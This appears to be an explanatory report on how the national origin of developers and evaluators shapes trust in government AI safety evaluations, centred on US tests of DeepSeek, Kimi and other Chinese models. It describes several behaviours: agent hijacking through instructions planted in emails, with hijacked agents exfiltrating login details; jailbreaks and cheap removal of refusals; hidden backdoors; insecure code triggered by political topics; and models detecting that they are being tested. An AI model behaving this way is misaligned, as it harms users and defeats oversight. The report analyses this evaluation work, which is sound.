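# How national origin shapes the credibility and use of AI safety evaluations

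## What AI safety evaluations are and where national origin enters

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it refuses to do and how it behaves under attack. Developers run these tests on their own models, and since 2023 governments have run them too. Some governments now test models from rival countries and publish the results. Most of the public examples are American tests of Chinese models, including those from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, though Chinese institutions have also tested foreign models. Readers have to judge how good each test was. Many also consider which country made the model and which country ran the test, but they disagree about how much this should matter.

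### What evaluators measure

Tests of dangerous capability measure how far a model can get with a task that could be misused to cause harm, such as breaking into computers or helping to make a biological weapon. In July 2026 two government bodies, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (CAISI), set Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the attack's steps grew longer and more specialised towards the end, where the model had to tamper with the company's software supply chain and then steal data. Kimi K3's score, the average step it reached, was 17. The agencies concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directed it and gave it a way in. A high score on such a test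 is evidence both that a model could be misused and that it is capable.

Safeguards are measures against misuse. Developers train some into the model, so that it declines certain requests, and add others around it, such as filters that block a prompt or an answer. To test them, an evaluator makes harmful requests and records the results. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 helped develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without refusing. Capability and safeguards can vary independently, so a weak model with no safeguards may be less dangerous than a strong one whose safeguards usually hold.

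Other evaluations test how well a model resists attacks, in which the victim may be the user. In a jailbreak test, the evaluator writes prompts meant to make the model answer a request it would normally refuse. In an agent hijacking test, the evaluator gives an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) an ordinary job such as sorting email, plants an instruction in one of the messages, and counts how often the agent follows it. CAISI ran both kinds of test on DeepSeek's models in 2025 and reported that they were far more vulnerable than American ones, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

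The same evaluation also measured political slant by how often a model repeated inaccurate narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. Digital Watch put this rate at four times that of the American models. For this measure, the evaluator must decide which narratives are inaccurate, whereas checking whether an agent has stolen a file doesn't require a position on the history of Taiwan. The evaluator's own country can therefore affect the standard most easily in this kind of measurement. UK AISI's examples of its research areas include cyber misuse, safeguards and how AI could influence people's views, but not testing whether a model follows a government's line.

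Most published findings about foreign models are comparisons, so they depend on which model the evaluator uses as the reference. CAISI used several reference models when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. According to NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency), DeepSeek scored 44% on PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI built itself. That was far behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 78% and slightly ahead of the smaller GPT-5.4 mini at 41%. Both comparisons are correct, but each on its own would give a reader quite a different impression of the Chinese model.

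Some of the material in these documents has little to do with safety. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers performance, cost and worldwide adoption alongside security and censorship. Cost and adoption matter to a government that wants to know how its industry compares with a rival's, but a higher running cost does not make a model more dangerous.

### Open-weight and closed models

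Whether an outsider can run these tests depends on how the developer releases the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model), run them on their own machines and modify them. The evaluator needs no permission, and the developer cannot watch the test or alter the model halfway through. Another evaluator can later repeat the work on the same file. This freedom is also a drawback for safety, because a user who runs the model privately avoids any filters in the developer's service and can train the model to stop refusing requests.

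A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed provider. After release, anyone with an account can send it prompts, but the developer sets the terms, the service's filters stay on, and the developer can close the account. Testing before release, or with the safeguards switched off, requires the developer's consent. CAISI has obtained consent through agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from May 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary scheme that gives the federal government up to 30 days' access before release. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether that scheme would feed into CAISI's testing or run alongside it.

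A developer can also release a model first and publish its weights later. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) dates from the days in between.

The result is an imbalance in who can examine whom. Several of China's leading developers publish their weights, so an American agency can test their models whether or not they like it. The leading American models are closed, and a Chinese laboratory that wanted to examine one before release would have to ask an American company. This goes some way to explain why the public record is mostly American tests of Chinese models, quite apart from anyone's motives. The stakes of open-weight testing have also risen. UK AISI found in 2026 that the gap between open-weight and closed models in cyber capability had shrunk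 that year, as Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported. (Jack Clark, who writes that newsletter, is a co-founder of Anthropic, a maker of closed models.)

### The public evaluators

The American body has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the first AI Safety Summit, according to the encyclopedia entry *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. By 12 October 2026, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation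 and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the State Department ordered its staff to adopt it that month (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*). Most of the centre's assessments of Chinese models came out under the name CAISI, which remains more familiar.

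NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. CAISI must also assess the capabilities of both "U.S. and adversary" systems, but it is assigned to look for backdoors (deliberately inserted hidden behaviour) and malign foreign influence only in adversaries' systems. It must also defend American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure American dominance of international standards. The body that measures rival models must therefore also promote the home industry's interests abroad. CAISI is small, with funding of $10 million a year, and had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

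UK AISI dates from the same month in 2023 and changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security" in 2025. It is much larger than CAISI and reports having £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release, and gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. It belonged to the science ministry until July 2026, when the Prime Minister moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). It often tests foreign models. Three months before the Kimi K3 test, it evaluated Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), the technology secretary describes interest from many other countries in learning from the institute's work.

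Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments set up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, which covers the choice of benchmarks, the settings that make two evaluations comparable, and how hard evaluators should try to draw out a model's full ability. China is not a member, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) noted that the network had left it out from the start.

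China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its eight founding institutions include Tsinghua University, Peking University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. Its Chinese name means "network" rather than "association", and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found the literal translation accurate because in 2025 CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget of its own and mainly spoke for China abroad. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, had confirmed that the government backed it. In July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed workshop on evaluation and standards in Shanghai with more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants, according to *Closed-Door Evening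 Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. The computer scientist Andrew Yao told participants that trust would come from "open methodologies, shared standards, and reproducible evaluations".

CnAISDA's member institutions do the testing. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise concerned with AI safety, developed a framework for managing the risks of advanced models. In 2025 they published an analysis that applied the framework to Chinese and non-Chinese models. The laboratory ran its tests with the British software Inspect, and AI Frontiers saw its choice of risks and methods as a move towards American and British practice, though from a much less developed base. CAICT also evaluates models, and in July 2026 it called on organisations worldwide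 to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity. American law complicates cooperation with one founding member of CnAISDA, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In March 2025 the United States put the academy on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. Scientific conversation remains lawful, but the boundary between that and prohibited technology transfer is unclear.

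### The developer's country and the evaluator's country

National origin here means the country whose law and government an organisation answers to. The developer's origin raises doubts about the model, such as whether a government could make the company plant hidden behaviour or whether censorship in its home country has shaped the model's answers. The evaluator's origin raises doubts about the findings, because the evaluator chooses which models to test, which reference models to compare them with and which results to publish.

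An evaluator and the model it tests may come from the same country or different ones. CAISI tests American models under its agreements and Chinese models without any agreement. UK AISI tests both from a third country, though one allied with the United States. Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models from China and from abroad. Critics may doubt the evaluator or the model, and evidence that resolves one doubt may not resolve the other. If a British or Singaporean team replicates an American finding about a Chinese model, there is much less reason to suspect that American interests produced the finding, but the replication does not rule out a backdoor that neither team knew how to trigger.

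Public debate often skips both doubts and focuses on whose products to buy. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) complained that Washington and Beijing had spent a week in July arguing about whose models other countries should use, when the more important news was what a model had done.

### Trusted, weaponised, discounted

A finding is trusted when people outside the evaluator's government rely on it for a decision that matters to them. Praise is weak evidence of trust compared with actions, such as a ministry or company changing what it buys because of a foreign evaluator's result, or a developer fixing a flaw that a foreign agency reported.

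A government or company weaponises a finding when it uses the finding to gain an advantage over a competitor and claims more than the test measured. The finding itself may be accurate. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Lutnick warned that relying on such models was "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). The results on hijacking partly support that warning, but the results on cost do not, so this may be an example of weaponisation.

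Someone discounts a finding when they give it less weight because of who made the model or ran the test, without pointing to a fault in the method. For example, a Chinese reader may dismiss a bad result because the tester was American, and an American reader may dismiss a good result because the model is Chinese. One check is whether the reader would accept the same result from a different evaluator or about a different developer's model.

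Discounting an evaluation because of its national origin is sometimes justified. Suppose an evaluator would report a serious weakness 90% of the time when the weakness exists and 10% of the time when it does not. Its report then multiplies the odds that the weakness is real by nine. If national interest led the same evaluator to report the weakness 60% of the time when it did not exist, the report would multiply the odds by only 1.5. Outsiders rarely know this false-alarm rate, and replication is one of the few ways to estimate it.

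### Three views

Some argue that a model's risk depends partly on which country its developer answers to, because a government can compel a company in ways that no test score shows. Others argue that evaluations of foreign models serve national competition, because the government running the test has a stake in the result. A third view is that measurement can be separated from origin if evaluators publish their methods and someone in another country can repeat the work.

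Evidence can address the questions that divide these views. If evaluators elsewhere find the same weaknesses in Chinese models that CAISI reports, competition explains less of CAISI's findings than critics suppose. It explains more if the evaluators lack independence, or if they publish bad results about foreign models and withhold those about domestic ones. If testing cannot rule out deliberately hidden behaviour, some risk from a model's origin remains whatever the model's score. It also matters whether governments and buyers act on test results at all. The longest records on that question, and on what inspection can settle, come from earlier disputes over Huawei's telecom equipment and Kaspersky's antivirus software.

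## The view that a model's country of origin is part of its risk

Many American officials and analysts hold that a model's risk depends partly on the government its developer answers to, and some in China hold a similar view of American technology. They argue that a state can compel companies under its authority to help it, that tests can miss some of a model's behaviour, and that businesses and public services that depend on a model find it slow and expensive to replace. On this view, a good test result cannot clear a model whose developer answers to an adversary, because the test may not have triggered the behaviour that matters and the state can make new demands of the developer later. A government that accepts this argument treats the developer as a high-risk vendor, meaning a supplier that it restricts because of ties to another state, whatever the measured quality of its products.

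### What a government can require of a developer

Remler (2026) gives the fullest account of the legal step in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts". Rules from 2021 require Chinese companies to report software vulnerabilities to the government before they tell the public, so the intelligence services can learn of a weakness before the people exposed to it. Rules from 2022 and 2023 require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values" and give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Remler concludes that in China "any company can function as an instrument of state power".

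This is an advocate's reading of the statutes. The duty to assist is broad but does not mention altering a product, and the intelligence law also requires the agencies to respect organisations' lawful rights. Those rights offer less protection if, as Remler points out about demands for data, a company cannot appeal to an independent court.

Remler's evidence concerns what the Chinese state could order, and includes no actual order to sabotage a model. Much of his case does not need one, since he thinks Chinese models spread the party's influence "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". His best support comes from CAISI, which asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and measured how far they repeated Chinese Communist Party positions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.3% in Chinese, and its update four months later scored 25.7%, while American models scored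 between 1.4% and 3.6%. CAISI ran the Chinese models on local machines, so the slant was in the trained weights and not in a filter on DeepSeek's website. Chinese regulation therefore seems to affect the model itself. But CAISI found the slant by asking ordinary questions, so it is not an example of behaviour that tests miss.

American law gives the US government considerable power over American developers too. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American communication and cloud companies to hand over data they control in response to a valid legal demand, even if they store it abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets the government compel such companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners overseas without a warrant for each target. The government can also restrict what foreigners may buy. In early June 2026 the Commerce Department put export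 controls on Anthropic's newest products because of their hacking abilities, and it had lifted them by 9 July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). Unlike a Chinese company, an American company can fight a government demand in independent courts, but this gives less protection to its customers abroad, whom Section 702 was written to target.

### The House committees' report

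On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, about American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen had opened the investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They told Anysphere that the issue "is not simply market competition" but a growing reliance on models shaped by Chinese strategic aims, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. In July they added the delivery company DoorDash to the investigation. The committees collected documents and internal evaluation records from the three companies, received classified briefings, and consulted security executives and leading AI developers, some of whom may have a commercial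 interest in the findings.

The last of the report's five findings makes its main claim about testing, that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes some of the evidence. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic, which a standard coding test would not cover. They also cite assessments that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) can build complete cyber exploits on its own, and an estimate that someone could cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for $4,400. The results for Z.ai's model are alarming, but evaluators did detect them, and users can also strip the safeguards from American open-weight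 models.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, found this in several Chinese models, and that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the laboratory's measure of test awareness. Anthropic reported test awareness in its own models in 2025, so the problem also weakens evaluations of American models.

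The chairmen compare Chinese AI with two earlier cases. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Drones from the Chinese company DJI then spread through police forces, farms and power companies before the federal government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025. The chairmen write in their joint report that Washington had early warning both times but responded "far too late". They expect AI to be harder to remove than a radio on a tower, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Anysphere, for example, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only when an outside developer identified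 the Moonshot model.

*US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that DoorDash estimated it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but said it could abandon most of its other uses almost immediately. Dependence is therefore a serious problem for some systems and a minor one for others. The comparison with Huawei probably fits a model deep inside a bank's software better than one that summarises customer complaints.

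Smalley (2026) outlines the report's 12 recommendations in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairmen want a national effort to build American open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that would tell buyers which models a product contains. They would ban Chinese models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, and would let federal agencies and contractors use them for government work only under a narrow waiver. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. The bans would depend on the developer's country, so a Chinese model with excellent evaluation results would still need a waiver.

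In their July letter to DoorDash, which appears in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen accepted that companies choose Chinese models for sound practical reasons. They called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", and they do not propose to ban the models from ordinary commercial use.

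### An assessment within 72 hours

Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security risk assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. The deadline would apply to new model families and significant upgrades. The tests would cover at least agent hijacking, jailbreaking and censorship, and officials would receive any classified results within 96 hours. He suggests Congress give CAISI at least $10 million to $20 million a year for this work. When he wrote in June 2026, the department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after finishing the analysis. By then many companies had adopted the models.

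Faster assessments would help buyers find obvious weaknesses but would do little to detect the hidden backdoors that most worry people who hold this view. Suppose a model without a backdoor passes a three-day assessment 95% of the time, and a model with a well-hidden backdoor passes it 94% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 94/95, or about 0.99, so the buyer learns almost nothing about whether the model has one. The buyer would learn something definite about how the model will behave in use if it failed a test for agent hijacking.

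On this view, bad test results count against a Chinese model, but good results hardly count in its favour. That is defensible for hidden behaviour, where passing a test is weak evidence of safety, but not for hijacking or jailbreaks, where a good score is evidence of a more secure model, whoever made it. Remler does not expect testing to settle whether to trust a supplier. He wants Washington to use the results to target stronger measures, such as export controls and investment restrictions, more accurately.

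### The distillation advisory

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own large models. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and say the companies used proxy services to get round regional restrictions and spread their requests over many routes to avoid detection.

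The agencies say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a weaker charge than saying the government directed them, and it does not show that Beijing compelled anyone. The advisory also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September 2025.

After a similar American accusation about Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

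Even if every detail is right, the advisory is about how the models were made and contains little about whether they are safe to use. Its three main recommendations are that American developers detect suspicious accounts, subtly degrade the answers those accounts receive, and share intelligence with each other. A buyer might reasonably trust a developer less for using disguised accounts, but that judgment is about the company's conduct and would apply equally to an American company that did the same.

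### The Chinese version

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, made the best-known Chinese statement of this kind in September 2026, in the journal of the country's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capability. Chen warned that some countries and organisations could now find large numbers of vulnerabilities and carry out complex attacks on China's critical infrastructure. He also criticised "closed-source ecosystems" and foreign export controls. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, or discuss China's own hacking.

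The House chairmen fear what may happen to Americans who use Chinese models, whereas Chen fears that others may use American models to attack China. Capability tests are more directly relevant to Chen's concern because they can show whether a model is able to carry out such attacks, though not who will order them.

The argument about dependence has a closer Chinese counterpart. The magazine *Wenhua Zongheng* translated Remler's report into Chinese and added an introduction, which also appeared on Huxiu as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The introduction argues that the United States can use the world's reliance on its software, payment systems and satellites as a weapon, and cites the restrictions on Russia's access to American software after the invasion of Ukraine. It also tells readers to treat the report critically, as the product of hawkish, adversarial thinking.

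China's restrictions on AI services are less explicitly based on origin. Any public-facing service must pass a government security review and register before launch, as Martin notes, and this applies to Chinese developers too. But an American developer would struggle to meet the content rules without censoring its model. American companies also keep their services out of China themselves, which is why the developers in the distillation advisory needed proxies.

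### What remains when users run the model themselves

The argument is strongest for a service that the developer hosts. Someone who sends prompts to a server in China exposes their data to Chinese legal demands. They also have no technical means of checking that the model answering is the one the company advertised, as Remler points out. Users of American services can't check this either. Downloading the weights changes much of the picture:

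| Risk | Developer hosts the model | User runs the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Government obtains user data from the developer | Yes | No, if the user's system sends the developer nothing |
| Developer secretly swaps or alters the model | Yes | No, because the user keeps a fixed copy |
| Developer or its government ends access | Yes | Only to newer versions |
| Political slant from training | Yes | Yes, unless the user retrains it away |
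| Weak resistance to hijacking | Yes | Yes, though other software can help |
| Behaviour hidden in the weights | Yes | Yes |

The House committees acknowledge, according to IANS, that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data directly to China. Airbnb runs its Chinese models this way. Remler calls local hosting a counterargument to his case, but replies that the downloaded model still has its slant and weak security. He is right, but evaluators can measure both, and a buyer can compare the results with those of an American model. If a model scores well on both, its developer's country adds no further risk on those two points, though it may help explain a bad score.

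He also argues that the line between critical and harmless uses is unstable, since code that a model writes for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor. This is a better reason to track which models companies use than to exclude Chinese models everywhere, because an American model could also introduce a flaw into the start-up's code, and the contractor would need to know about that too.

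Downloading a model does not remove the risk of deliberately hidden behaviour. Any developer, rogue employee or person who tampered with the training data could put it there, and the user would find it equally hard to detect in each case. The developer's country matters because it affects who might want to plant a backdoor and whom they would target. An American power company has more reason to worry about Beijing's intentions than Washington's, and the reverse is true for a Chinese one.

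## The view that evaluations of foreign models serve national competition

The US government wants the world to buy American AI, and critics of its tests of Chinese models argue that a competitor's evaluation deserves little weight. They object to the models CAISI chooses to test, the comparisons it makes, how officials announce the results and how the government wants to use them.

Bias can affect which models, reference models and questions an evaluator chooses, how the evaluator runs and scores the test, and what people say about the score afterwards. Bias in running or scoring the test makes the score wrong. If the bias is only in the choices made beforehand or in how people present the result, the score can be accurate, but readers may still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

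### The choice of models

CAISI's mandate supports the critics' case. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs the renamed centre to assess the adoption of foreign AI and "the state of international AI competition", examine "adversary" systems and secure American dominance of standards. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw the new name as a move away from public accountability and towards "global competitiveness above all".

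CAISI's publications fit this reading. According to NIST's list of them, all the models CAISI has publicly assessed since its renaming come from Chinese developers, with American models used for comparison. NIST also records that the institute had earlier published hijacking tests of an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. UK AISI, by contrast, had published only on American systems until 2026, as Remler complained in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

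A reader who counts the weaknesses in CAISI's reports will find mostly weaknesses in Chinese models, even if American models have just as many. This selection bias would remain even if every number in the reports were correct. Rivalry is not its only cause, since CAISI can test open-weight models without asking anyone's permission.

### The choice of reference models and measures

An evaluator can mislead people with accurate numbers by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose an American model and a foreign model are equally good overall, and each of 20 benchmarks is as likely to favour one as the other. About ten will favour the American model, and an evaluator who published only those would show it ahead on every published benchmark.

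CAISI says it guarded against this in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by choosing its benchmarks before it saw the results. DeepSeek's own technical report put the model about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind the frontier. The difference came largely from three benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, two of which are not public, so outsiders can't run them. V4 Pro trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points on those three, but beat it on four of the other six.

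Private benchmarks have an advantage because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. A model that does well on public questions and badly on private ones may have learned the public ones. One of the two private benchmarks comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, so the government did not write all the hidden questions. Outsiders have to trust CAISI's account of the other, PortBench, which the agency wrote itself.

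The cost comparison is open to a different objection. CAISI excluded American models that performed much worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost much more per token (the unit of text by which developers charge), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The price filter removed the American models that would have made DeepSeek look cheapest, although it also limited the comparison to models that a buyer might see as substitutes. DeepSeek was still cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, and CAISI listed this among its main findings.

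In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI had reached the opposite conclusion about cost. Its summary said that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but this was based on a comparison with one model, GPT-5 mini, which was 35% cheaper on average. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) then reported that American models in general cost around 35% less to run. The article also noted that DeepSeek had released a newer model that week, which CAISI had not tested.

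### Lutnick's statement

Lutnick called the 2025 study a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said its results made clear that "American AI dominates". According to NIST, he added that DeepSeek's weakness was not just technical and showed why depending on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI's tests of three models from one Chinese company could not show that all foreign AI, including models from allied countries, is dangerous. A low score in mathematics also does not make a model dangerous. In a separate post on X, Lutnick warned against "allowing our adversaries to control AI", but CAISI had not measured whether anyone in China could control a model after a user downloaded it. In its own summary, CAISI was more cautious, writing that the security weaknesses and censorship "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security.

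Organisations outside government have also exaggerated findings. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. According to Lawfare, CrowdStrike's researchers suggested that the model "may have unintentionally learned" to associate certain words with something negative, and noted that other models might have similar triggers. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, put "intentionally" in the title of its brief on the finding. The brief did not change CrowdStrike's numbers, but its title presented a possible side effect of training as deliberate sabotage.

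### What Washington wants the findings for

Politicians used the 2025 evaluation immediately. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* reported that Representative Darin LaHood hoped it would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. In the same article, a consultant called the spread of Chinese models "Huawei on steroids". TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported that by July 2026, lobbyists were urging the administration to treat Chinese open models as a security threat.

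Remler is unusually open in Just Security that test results should provide the evidence for restrictions, including a rule that could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models. He proposes a standard that both American and foreign models would have to pass, and says no Chinese model would come close. But the standard would partly measure ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, a test that an American model is unlikely to fail.

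Restricting a product after it fails a fair test is ordinary regulation, but critics worry that officials who already want the restriction also pay for the test and decide when to publish the results. Yet the Commerce Department has passed up chances to embarrass Chinese developers. Remler, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then went unpublished for months while Commerce leaders hesitated. In August 2026, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing some results on how Chinese models manipulate their answers. Neither episode fits a simple campaign to discredit China, though both show that officials can control what the public sees.

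### Hartford's critique

Eric Hartford, a developer who makes "uncensored" open models such as Dolphin, calls the 2025 evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He sees it as an attempt to protect American companies that sell access to closed models.

Hartford accepts many of the results, including that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than American models with heavy safety training, sometimes echo the Chinese government, and do slightly worse on some benchmarks. He also thinks people should worry about sending sensitive data to DeepSeek's own service, as they should with any foreign cloud provider.

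He denies that any of this shows malice. CAISI reported no backdoor, spyware or data theft in the model weights, and Hartford is right to stress this, because people online were claiming that the weights were compromised. But CAISI had not made that claim, and the lack of a reported backdoor does not show that none exists.

Hartford also accuses CAISI of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's service and a downloaded copy, by counting downloads as evidence of spread while warning of national security risks. According to Ticong, CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, so its security results apply to the local use that Hartford defends. Hartford invites readers to run the model on their own computer and monitor the network to see that it sends nothing. This test would show that the weights do not contact China by themselves, but not how well the model resists agent hijacking. In CAISI's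 simulations, hijacked agents sent out users' login details, and an agent running on the user's own machine could do the same.

Hartford's complaints about missing comparisons are stronger. CAISI did not test American models for American bias, and it left out open models such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral. Hartford suspects that DeepSeek resists jailbreaks poorly because less was spent on its safety training, and that open models generally have fewer safeguards than closed ones. If so, CAISI measured a real weakness, but readers were wrong to blame it on China. CAISI did include one American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, which Hartford calls "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but one is too few to separate the effect of the developer's country from that of open release. Whatever the cause, the weakness matters to a company deciding whether to install DeepSeek.

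Hartford asks readers to imagine that China had published a government report calling Llama a surveillance tool because it was vulnerable to jailbreaks. He says Americans would call it protectionism. CAISI never described DeepSeek's weights as a surveillance tool, but the comparison helps in judging Lutnick's statement. Few Americans would accept a Chinese minister's claim that flaws in one American company's models made all foreign AI dangerous.

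### Responses from China

Chinese officials have mostly responded to American restrictions and accusations, and have said little about the test results. In February 2025, after several countries restricted DeepSeek, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China would never encourage companies to collect or store data illegally, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). His statement does not address the fear that Chinese law allows the government to demand data legally. When the US Commerce Department banned DeepSeek from its devices the following month, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to "overstretching the concept of national security", according to *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues* (Zhou, 2025). Both comments came before CAISI's evaluation.

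China responded more sharply to the American distillation advisory of September 2026. Its commerce ministry again defended distillation as common practice and accused Washington of double standards, "technological hegemony" and trying to suppress competition. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to act against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Mao urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations", but said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026).

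Chinese commentators make a broader argument about motive. In Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), Zhou Mi of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation says the allegations reflect American politicians' anxiety about China's progress. The introduction to the Chinese translation of Remler's report, on Huxiu, says the various "security threats" are ultimately used to lobby the US government to suppress China.

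These responses do not identify a faulty benchmark or a wrongly scored answer. People who use them to dismiss CAISI's findings are doing so because of the evaluator's origin. Chinese state media are also more willing to trust evaluations that are favorable to Chinese models. The Global Times article that carries Zhou's criticism also cites unnamed "evaluations" to show that Kimi K3 is close to the world's leading closed models.

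### Testing the charge of bias

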